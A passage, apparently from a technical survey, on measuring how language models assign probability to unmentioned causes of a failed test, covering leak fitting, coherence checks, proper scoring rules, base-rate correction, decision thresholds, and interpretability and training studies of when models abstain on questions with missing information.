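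But Li and colleagues found that naming possibilities explicitly could also lower the probability a model gives them. Support theory predicts that "either B or C" will seem more likely than "not A" when A, B and C are the only possibilities. Token readings for "either B or C" were instead lower than for "not A", by 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 5 points for the decision model Jev. A tester therefore can't correct for the list by adding a fixed amount and has to measure its effect on each model.

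For the failed test, the tester asks the model the same question in two separate conversations, each with a different list of possible causes. The first list contains the edit, the library upgrade and "anything this log does not mention". The second splits the last entry into interference from another process, a full disk, a network fault and "any other cause this log does not mention". If the model gives the single entry 15% and the four entries a total of 30%, splitting the entry has doubled the probability of an unmentioned cause. The tester can only find out which figure is better calibrated by using failures whose causes are known.

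The named entries still count as outside causes in this comparison because the log doesn't mention them. Their boundaries must be clear to avoid the misfiling that Russo and Kolzow found with fault trees.

### Inferring the probability from other judgments

The fourth method works without asking the model about unmentioned causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) gave more than 20 language models the same 11 problems that 48 New York University students had answered in a 2017 study. Each problem has two causes that can independently produce one effect. In a version about sociology, for example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility.

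The reasoner then reads what someone has observed and gives a probability from 0 to 100. Three of the 11 problems are about how likely the effect is when neither, one or both of the causes are present. Two are about whether knowing about one cause changes the probability of the other. The other six are about how likely a cause is when the effect has or hasn't occurred. The problems include no frequencies, so none has a single correct answer, and each reasoner has to supply its own assumptions.

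The researchers recovered these assumptions by fitting a leaky noisy-OR model, the kind derived earlier, to each reasoner's answers. With C₁ and C₂ equal to 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of the effect is

P(E|C₁,C₂) = 1-(1-b)(1-m₁)^C₁(1-m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the leak. A computer searches for the values that minimise the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the reasoner's answers to all 11 problems. Two invented reasoners illustrate how the answers determine the value of b.

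| | Reasoner 1 | Reasoner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when both causes are absent | 10% | 40% |
| Effect when one cause is present | 82% | 70% |
| Effect when both are present | 96% | 85% |
| Fitted leak | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fitted strength of each cause | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean strength minus leak | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When both stated causes are absent, only something unmentioned can produce the effect, so the first row gives the leak directly. The other problems help confirm it. If the effect has occurred and one cause is absent, a leak of zero means the other cause must be present. In the same situation, if each cause is present half the time, Reasoner 1 should give the other cause a probability of 89% and Reasoner 2 only 64%.

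The fitted values also imply an outside probability, which is the chance that unmentioned causes alone produced the effect when one cause is present and the effect occurs. It is about 2% for Reasoner 1 and 29% for Reasoner 2.

Dettki and colleagues summarise each reasoner by the mean strength of the two causes minus the leak (the last row of the table). A value near 1 means that the stated causes almost always produce the effect and that hardly anything else does. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. A smaller group scored below the students when answering directly, but rose to about the students' level or slightly above it when told to think step by step. Models that already scored high hardly changed, and some dropped slightly, so step-by-step reasoning did little to make the strictest models allow more for unmentioned causes.

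Weak causes can lower the score as much as a large leak does, so the score can hide how much probability a model gives to unmentioned causes. A reasoner with causal strengths of 0.5 and no leak gets the same score as one with strengths of 0.9 and a leak of 0.4, but only the second allows for unmentioned causes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a workshop paper on the same problems, reports the leak separately. It groups the models by whether they follow two rules: learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely when the effect is known to have occurred, and should make no difference when nothing is known about the effect.

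| Models in the workshop paper | Leak | Strength of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow both rules clearly | 0–0.1 | 0.75–0.99 |
| Break the second rule or follow the first only weakly | 0.15–0.62 | 0.25–0.82 |

For the first group, whose models reasoned most consistently about the stated causes, these ranges imply that unmentioned causes alone account for at most about 3% of effects when one stated cause is present. For the second group, the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

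The pattern does not depend entirely on the noisy-OR formula. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of four models, used a logistic curve, which fitted the answers better. The curve's average fitted values imply that the probability of the effect when both causes are absent is about 23% for the students, 6% for Claude 3 Opus and 1% for GPT-4o. The probability is 28% for Gemini Pro and 32% for GPT-3.5, but the curve fitted their answers less well.

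### What a low leak means

Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts don't specify whether unmentioned causes should count. This is a serious limitation, because someone who reads "high urbanisation causes high social mobility" in a puzzle may reasonably assume that the puzzle describes everything relevant. The 2025 study even introduced the causes by asking the reader to assume a world that "works like this". Setting the leak near zero is then a fair response to the task, and the students may have read the task differently.

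The leak fitted to the students' answers may also be too high. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, whereas the models typed a number. The 2025 study notes that the slider could have drawn answers towards the middle of the scale. This would raise low answers for "both causes absent", and therefore raise the fitted leak.

A control with three versions of each problem would distinguish these explanations. The first keeps the original wording. The second adds that nothing else can cause the effect, so the correct leak is zero. The third adds that other causes exist and produce the effect in 30 of 100 cases where both stated causes are absent, so the correct leak is 0.3. Both people and models would type their answers.

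If a model's leak is near zero in the first two versions and about 0.3 in the third, the model treated the original problem as complete. If the leak stays near zero in the third, the model neglects other causes even when told about them. A clearly positive leak among people in the second version would suggest that they avoid extreme answers. A fourth version could mention that other causes exist without giving a frequency, to measure how much probability each reasoner gives them by default.

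The studies show that most models treat a short causal story as nearly complete. Until someone runs such a control, we can't conclude that the same models would treat a debugging log that way, since a log never contains a statement that an edit causes failures.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

A tester can also check whether a model's answers are consistent without knowing what caused any failure. If the entries are mutually exclusive, the probabilities of the listed causes and the remainder should sum to one. For the failed test, making the entries mutually exclusive requires a separate entry for failures that the edit and an outside cause produced together.

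This check works only if the tester asks about each entry separately, because the probabilities Jev assigns to a whole list always sum to one. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about three labels one at a time, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

A more demanding check uses the law of total probability. If exactly one of several explanations z is true, the probability of an event X should satisfy

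P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X|z)

In *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), Peter Potash tested whether seven models' answers follow this law. One problem asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. The correct probability that one particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Combining these gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307, which should match the answer when a model is asked directly how likely the plant is to close. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the others.

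The table gives the gap between the direct and the combined answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1-p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column estimates the part of the gap that remains when the wording changes. This estimate gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
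|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The two best models differed from their own combined answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, so averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gap more. The estimates of the persistent part come from only 57 problems, and for Grok, GLM and Claude Opus they are compatible with zero.

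All seven models passed the simpler check, with probabilities for the possible explanations that typically summed to within 0.02 of one. Passing that check therefore doesn't guarantee passing the harder one. In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. Longer reasoning on the same question did not reduce the gap.

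Potash's problems list every possible explanation, so they don't test whether a model gives any probability to others. A model that gives outside causes zero probability everywhere could satisfy the law perfectly. But the same arithmetic can show when a model's stated probability for outside causes doesn't match its predictions.

Suppose the coding agent assigns a 10% probability to something outside the log having broken the test by itself, and 90% to the edit being the cause. The tester asks how likely the test is to fail again after someone undoes the edit. The agent gives 50% if the cause was outside the log and 2% if it was the edit. Combined with its 10% estimate, these imply about a 7% chance of failure. If the agent gives 26% when asked directly, that prediction corresponds to a 50% probability of an outside cause, five times the one it stated.

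## Scoring the answers

A tester can score a model once it has given an outside probability for each failure in a set and engineers have established the causes. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of causes the model names correctly, but accuracy can't measure how well calibrated the outside probabilities are.

### What accuracy misses

Suppose 100 failures each follow an edit. The edit caused 70 of them, and outside causes produced the other 30. A model that always names the edit as the most likely cause is right 70% of the time, whether it assigns outside causes a probability of 0%, 30% or 49%, because accuracy depends only on which cause it ranks first.

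Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score from stating anything other than their real probabilities, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse one. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, so a model whose real probability for an event is 30% can report 0% without lowering its expected score.

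Accuracy also gives no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the prompt to specify when a guess is worth the risk. Moon (2026) tested such a rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right exceeded t.

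With the threshold t at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. A model that abstains this often will have a low unsupported-answer rate regardless of how well it understands the evidence, so a tester has to report its needless-abstention rate as well.

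How often a named cause is unsupported depends on the mix of cases as well as the two rates. The model in the earlier example named a cause in 30 of 40 cases that called for abstention and in 54 of 60 answerable ones, so 36% of its 84 named causes were unsupported. If only one case in ten called for abstention, that share would be about 8% at the same two rates. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also separates the error rate among released answers from the chance that a case leads to a wrong released answer. In the original mix, unsupported answers make up 36% of the answers released and occur in 30% of all cases.

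### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let p be the probability the model gave that the cause lay outside the log, and let y be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score for one case is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln p if the cause lay outside and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. The tester averages either score over all cases, and lower is better. Some publications reverse the sign, and some add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the Brier score when there are two answers.

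Both scores are strictly proper. For the Brier score, suppose outside causes produce a share q of failures of a certain kind. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. The plain difference between p and y has no such property. With q at 30%, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, so a model would do best by always answering 0%. A tester who used it would be rewarding models for ruling out outside causes.

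The table scores four models on the 100 failures.

| Outside probability the model gives | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.30 | infinite |
| Always 5% | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 80% for the 30 outside cases, 10% for the other 70 | 0.019 | 0.14 |

For the model that always gives 5%, each of the 30 outside cases contributes 0.95², or 0.9025, and each of the other 70 contributes 0.05², or 0.0025. The average is 0.2725. The model that always gives 30% is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the outside cases from the others. The model in the last row does, which statisticians call discrimination.

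The Brier score combines the two. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula by grouping cases that received the same probability. If group k contains a share wₖ of the cases and received probability pₖ, a share qₖ of it had outside causes, and the overall share is ȳ, then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The terms measure miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty in the cases themselves. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for every model. The model that always says 5% has a miscalibration of 0.0625, and the one that always says 30% has none. Neither discriminates between cases. The model that sorts the cases has a miscalibration of 0.019, because outside causes produced all the failures it rated at 80% and none of those it rated at 10%. However, its discrimination of 0.21 cancels the uncertainty term. A tester who looked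 only at calibration would rank it below the model that always says 30%.

Correcting a model's probabilities can reduce its calibration error while making its predictions worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a correction method for image classifiers that its inventors had judged by calibration error alone. On one set of images, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh, but it more than doubled both the Brier score and the share of wrong classifications, which rose from 4.9% to 11%.

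The logarithmic score is infinite for a model that gives 0% to something that then happens. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compare this to a bettor who splits all their money between two outcomes in proportion to the forecast, and so loses everything when an outcome forecast at zero happens. They avoid the infinity by replacing 0 with one in a million. Always saying 0% then scores 4.1, but would score 2.1 if the replacement were one in a thousand, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Since models tend to state round numbers, a 0% may also be only a small probability rounded down. The Brier score is the safer main measure, with a separate count of how often the model says exactly zero.

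### How many outside causes the test contains

*PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the overall share q of cases with outside causes gets a Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 if half the cases have outside causes and 0.09 if a tenth do. A score of 0.09 is therefore good in the first case but no better than a constant guess in the second.

Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they come from the same cases. To compare scores from different sets of cases, a tester can use a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's score to the constant guess's score. The skill score is 0.91 for the model that sorts the 100 failures and −0.30 for the one that always says 5%. Skill scores are generally not proper, though for the Brier score the gain from misstating a probability becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

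Whether a stated probability is calibrated also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a test has 500 failures with outside causes and 500 without, and a model assigns an 80% probability of an outside cause to 200 of the first group and 50 of the second. Of these 250 failures, 200 have outside causes, so the 80% is calibrated. Now suppose outside causes make up only 10% of failures where the model is used. Among 1,000 failures, the model will assign 80% at the same rates, to 40 of the 100 with outside causes and 90 of the other 900. Only 40 of these 130 failures, or about 31%, have outside causes.

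Elkan's theorem gives the general correction. If p is right where outside causes have a share b, the right probability where they have a share b′ is

p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

The formula assumes that only the share of failures with outside causes changes between the test and use (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Failures with and without outside causes must each look the same in both settings. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in share alone prior probability shift and distinguishes it from changes in the relationship between evidence and answer, which are generally hard to correct for. If a tester makes outside cases by deleting causes from logs, the gaps may be easier to notice than real ones, and the formula won't correct for that.

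The correction also requires that p was calibrated on the test cases. A model's estimates may already account for outside causes being rare. If such a model gives 31% for those 250 failures, it will look underconfident in the test but be right in use, and correcting its 31% would count the rarity twice. A tester can avoid this by telling the model how common outside causes are in the test set, or by building the set with the same share of outside causes as real records.

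### When to investigate

Suppose that looking beyond the log costs K, and that acting on a wrong visible cause costs L. With an outside probability of p, acting at once has an expected cost of pL, and investigating costs K. Investigating is cheaper when

p > K/L

If a search takes 20 minutes and repairing the wrong thing wastes 200 minutes, the threshold is 20/200, or 10%. Tammet and colleagues use the same rule to decide when a person should review an answer, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, describes it as a well-studied model that goes back to work from 1952.

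When the rule is applied to the 100 failures, telling the cases apart saves time only if the probabilities fall on the correct side of the threshold. A model that always gives 5% never triggers an investigation, and the 30 wrong repairs take 6,000 minutes. A model that always gives 30% triggers an investigation every time, which takes 2,000 minutes. The model that sorts the cases triggers investigations only for the 30 failures it rates at 80%, which takes 600 minutes. But its 10% for the others is exactly at the threshold. If it gave them 11%, every failure would be investigated, which would also take 2,000 minutes, even though the model would still tell the cases apart perfectly.

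The base-rate correction can also change the decision. If a 20% probability of an outside cause is calibrated on a test where half the failures have outside causes, it falls to about 3% where only a tenth do, and the search is no longer worthwhile.

The rule simplifies in several ways:

- It assumes that a search always finds an outside cause. If it succeeds only half the time, it prevents half as many wrong repairs, and the threshold doubles to 20%.
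- It assumes that the visible cause is right whenever no outside cause is responsible. If the model gives the edit 50%, a library upgrade 45% and outside causes 5%, the rule says to act, though repairing the edit would be wrong half the time.
- It treats L as fixed. Undoing an edit and rerunning the test may take two minutes and also show whether the edit mattered, which leaves little reason to search first.

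The costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known table of costs for bank loans in which refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Counting a search as free when it finds something would be the equivalent mistake in debugging. With costs of 20 and 200 minutes, the mistake lowers the threshold only from 10% to 9%, but with 100 and 200 it lowers it from 50% to 33%.

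A tester who doesn't know the users' ratio of K to L can use the Brier score, which gives equal weight to every ratio, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. The logarithmic score gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1. It counts a ratio of 10% almost three times as much as one of 50%, so it suits teams for whom searching takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake would do.

### Wrong confidence and wrong decisions

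A model that repairs the edit when it should have investigated may have made either of two errors. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them among four kinds of miscalibration. In semantic miscalibration, a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is correct. In metacognitive miscalibration, a model misjudges its own competence, so it answers when it should ask, abstain or hand the case over. The other two kinds concern random sampling and the variety of a model's output.

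The researchers apply this to premature closure in medicine and note that a model can misjudge its confidence without making a decision that conflicts with it, and the reverse. Suppose 30% of certain failures have outside causes, and a model should not repair the edit if it puts the chance of an outside cause above 10%. A model that estimates 2% and repairs the edit is acting consistently with a bad estimate. Better calibration would help it, but would not help a model that correctly estimates 30% and repairs the edit anyway. The researchers recommend recording both confidence and the decision on paired cases, some answerable and some lacking necessary details. A tester should also state how bad each kind of mistake is, since a model told to give its best guess is not wrong to answer when it estimates a 30% chance of an outside cause.

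To isolate the decision to answer or abstain, Moon showed models one of their own answers, the probability that it was correct and the threshold rule. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Models in two of the four families also relied heavily on their own confidence estimates, so the test doesn't fully separate errors in the decision from errors in confidence. Larger models may do better on this test, but not necessarily on real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions on real questions by only 3.4 points. In an earlier study that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by never answering.

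One remedy is to let ordinary software compare the probability with the threshold. Moon tried this with the models' recalibrated estimates of whether their answers were correct. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of questions instead of 7% and scored higher. But when Moon calibrated the method on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than always abstaining. A team could apply K/L outside its debugging agent in the same way, but it would first need to calibrate the agent on resolved failures like the new ones.

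Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence follows its decision more closely than it follows correctness, so agreement between confidence and decision isn't evidence that the confidence is right.

### Risk-coverage curves

A team may let a model name causes only when the outside probability is low and send the other failures to engineers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk as its error rate on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold for answering changes gives a risk-coverage curve. On the 100 failures, the model that sorts them can name the edit as the cause 70 times without a mistake, and its risk then rises to 30% as it answers the rest. The model that assigns 30% to every failure can't tell which ones are safer to answer, so its risk is about 30% at any coverage.

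The area under the curve summarises it in one number, about 0.05 for the model that sorts the failures and 0.30 for the other. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the area gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. With 100 cases, an error on the most confident answer counts about 500 times as much as one on the least confident. Reporting the risk at the coverage a team would use is more informative.

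The curve depends only on the order of the cases. If the model's probabilities were 8% and 1% instead of 80% and 10%, the curve would be the same, but with a 10% threshold the model would never investigate. One model in *TypedBench* (2026) was underconfident on every question in one group, yet its confidence separated its errors from its correct answers at least as well as any other tested model's did. When the benchmark withheld the true option and offered no "none of the above", that model's confidence fell only slightly and was the worst of all at separating these cases from ordinary ones. A good curve on ordinary questions is therefore no evidence that a model can detect causes outside its observation window.

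### Small and paired samples

If a model should abstain in 30 cases and doesn't name a visible cause in any of them, the usual formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width at 0%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases and recommends Bayesian intervals.

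Measuring calibration takes even more data, because the tester has to divide the cases into groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of ten failures a 30% chance of having an outside cause. Five or more of the ten will have one about 15% of the time. The squared gap between 30% and the observed share will average 0.021 in such groups, which is more than the total miscalibration of the model that sorted the 100 failures.

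When two models answer the same cases, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference case by case. Suppose one model errs on 30 of 100 cases and another on 20. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 10 points, plus or minus 12, which could be chance. But if the better model's 20 errors are all among the other's 30, the models disagree on ten cases and the better one is right on all ten. A result this one-sided would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. With matched records, however, counting two runs with identical text as independent cases makes the error bars too narrow.

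### When nobody knows the cause

Unexplained failures may be the ones with outside causes, so instead of leaving them out, a tester can score each one both as if its cause were outside and as if it were visible. Suppose a model gives each of 100 failures a 30% chance of having an outside cause, and engineers trace 20 to outside causes and 60 to visible ones but can't explain the other 20. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17 if all the unexplained failures had visible causes and 0.25 if they all had outside causes. If another model's highest possible score on the same failures is below 0.17, it did better whatever the missing causes were.

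In an artificial test, the tester may know the correct probability even though no one can determine the cause from the record. In the variant of the matched-record test proposed earlier, the probability of an outside cause should be 56% after a slow lookup. If a model's estimate is 40%, its error is 0.16, and the tester can square that error without knowing what happened in any single run.

For real failures, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with a reference distribution when a task has several valid responses, and they warn that the result depends on how the tester defines that reference. If four of ten engineers suspect an outside cause, an answer of 40% matches their split, but all ten may be working from the same incomplete log. A better check is to ask for a prediction that someone can verify, such as the probability that the test will fail again after someone undoes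 the edit. The tester can compute a Brier score for that prediction even if nobody finds the cause.

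## Noticing that information is missing and saying so

If the coding agent blames the edit for a failure that another process caused, it may not have noticed that the log leaves out other processes, or it may have noticed and blamed the edit anyway. Its answer is the same either way, so accuracy and Brier scores don't distinguish the two cases. To avoid the error, an agent that noticed the omission may only need a different instruction, but one that didn't must first learn to check what the log covers.

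The agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it detected missing information, as when it includes "I can't see what else was using the database" and then blames the edit anyway. If the reasoning doesn't mention the gap, the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input, may still reflect it. Researchers check this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations. If a probe can separate complete from incomplete records even where the model answered anyway, the activations contained information about the gap, but the model may not have used it. To find out, researchers strengthen, weaken or remove part of the network's activity and see whether the model becomes more likely to abstain.

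### Doubts in the written reasoning

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, counted how often each failure occurs. In one of their questions, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The task is to find how many slices are left, which is impossible without knowing how many the pizza had.

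Models that solved nearly all of the complete questions abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the questions with missing information. The lowest figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, although Gu and colleagues describe the group as frontier models. For two open models, they also had another language model judge whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information, and its judgments matched human labels about 96% of the time.

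| Response to a question with missing information | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without mentioning the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Mentions the gap and answers anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Mentions the gap and abstains | 18.6% | 21.1% |

The breakdown assumes that every abstention mentions the gap, and all 200 abstentions that people checked by hand did. Both failures are common, but in most unsupported answers the reasoning didn't mention the gap (about two thirds of DeepSeek's and 60% of Qwen's). To judge how much a mention means, a tester also needs to know how often the reasoning mentions missing information when the question is complete.

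Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that when models mentioned missing information, they needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify it. They then kept going, often by assuming a plausible value for the missing number. The reasoning models also had a larger gap between their answering and abstaining performance than versions of the same models without reasoning training, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

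### Vision models that answer without the evidence

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) looks for cases where models register that information is missing but don't say so. It has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. One problem in each pair is answerable. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable event has finished, or the question asks for something the video can't supply. For example, a model may have to predict which way a seesaw will tip from a video that ends too soon.

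Sixteen models answered the questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added line telling them to write "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Abstains when unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Abstains when unanswerable, added line | Abstains when answerable, ordinary prompt | Abstains when answerable, added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
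| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

With the added line, the first three models abstained much more on the unanswerable problems and hardly more on the answerable ones, so they could already tell many of the two kinds apart. Much of the change in Gemma was that it abstained more often on both kinds. In Zhu and Pu's tests, asking models to rule out other possible origins also had mixed effects.

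With the ordinary prompt, models abstained most often when the question contradicted the video. In the set with unpredictable events, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 6.5% of videos that stopped too soon but on 54.6% of questions with a false premise, such as a reference to a ball of a colour that never appears. GPT-5 Pro's figures were 0.4% and 23.8%. Models did much worse on questions that sounded reasonable but asked for a detail the video couldn't show, so the difference isn't simply between problems in the question and problems in the video. A debugging agent asked "Why did the test fail?" also has a reasonable-sounding question, whose wording doesn't indicate that information is missing.

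Pramono and colleagues found that models with visible reasoning had expressed doubt in that reasoning for only 17% to 24% of the unsupported answers examined. Qwen3-VL Think expressed doubt most often, yet it abstained less than its non-thinking counterpart. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, abstained more with reasoning switched on.

The researchers then trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, using one kind of unanswerable problem for training and another for testing. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one; guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on which two kinds of problem they used. Most results changed little when they limited the unanswerable problems to those the model had answered anyway. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that worked best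 for that test.

To check whether this information affects behaviour, Pramono and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations for unanswerable and answerable problems and added it to the activations while the model wrote its response. With the "I don't know" line in the prompt, adding it raised abstention on answerable problems from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. With the ordinary prompt, adding the difference had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests that the prompt determined whether the model acted on the signal. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, adding the difference worked about equally well with either prompt.

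Inducing abstention on an answerable problem doesn't show that the added activity means "evidence is missing", since activity that means "write 'I don't know'" would have the same effect. Better evidence is that the difference often also induced abstention on a kind of problem other than the one it came from. Abstention on other problems rose to 75% with differences computed from the scenes used for the wall problems, but to 15% with differences from scenes with unpredictable events.

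Pramono and colleagues suggest that missing information is obvious when a wall blocks the view, but less so when a video stops early, because the video still looks complete. The coding agent's log also looks complete, so a signal that responds to visibly blocked evidence might not respond to what is missing from the log.

### The components behind answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) traces a model's choice between answering and abstaining to particular components. The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used three sets of text questions. Some questions had no known answer, some asked for information that a passage didn't contain, and some required several documents, one of which the test makers had removed.

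Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unclear", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words. If this margin is positive, it predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

To find the components that control this margin, they proceeded in four steps:

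1. They attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component. Some components were attention heads, which move information between words, and others were layers that process each word separately.
2. A program adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. It repeated the adjustment while pushing every gate open, and again while pushing every gate shut.
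4. The researchers labelled a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed shut against the push to open it, and "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open against the push to shut it.

The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Up to about 80% of the way through the layers, activity favoured answering, even on questions where the model would rightly abstain. The margin in favour of answering then dropped sharply on those questions, but it kept rising for longer on questions that the model wrongly answered. The researchers conclude that a late abstention signal often fails to overturn an earlier tendency to answer.

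The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component that always favours answering can still count as abstention-promoting. When the commitment-promoting components were removed, the model switched from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), which is the opposite of what their name suggests. The researchers attribute this to the components helping the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

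Making the components that promote abstention up to three times as strong lowered the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, which mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Even a thousandfold increase left many unsupported answers.

A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately decided correctly whether to answer or abstain in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since half of the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. The classifier found no usable sign of a gap in many of the questions that models wrongly answered, so the study doesn't support the view that models nearly always register the gap.

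The questions with a removed document are the most similar to an incomplete log. On these questions, the models' margins favoured answering in only about 10% of unanswerable cases, but favoured abstaining in 42% of answerable ones. The models' tendency to answer too readily came from the other two sets of questions.

### Training models to act on what they notice

Several groups have trained models to abstain and tested them on all or part of AbstentionBench. AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets that mixes answerable questions with ones that lack context, contain a false premise, have no known answer, or are unanswerable for some other reason.

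Gu and colleagues call their May 2026 method Judge-Then-Solve. The model first learns from 1,091 examples to begin by listing what it knows, checking whether anything is missing, and writing "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. It then practises on further questions and earns points for:

- following this format;
- making its final response agree with its verdict;
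- abstaining on an incomplete question or correctly answering a complete one, with a point deducted for abstaining on a complete one.

A small adjustment also favours shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an incomplete question. The next table combines results from four parts of AbstentionBench and a set of questions with missing premises.

| Model and method | Mentions the gap | Abstains when information is missing | Correct on complete questions |
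|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt to check for gaps | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
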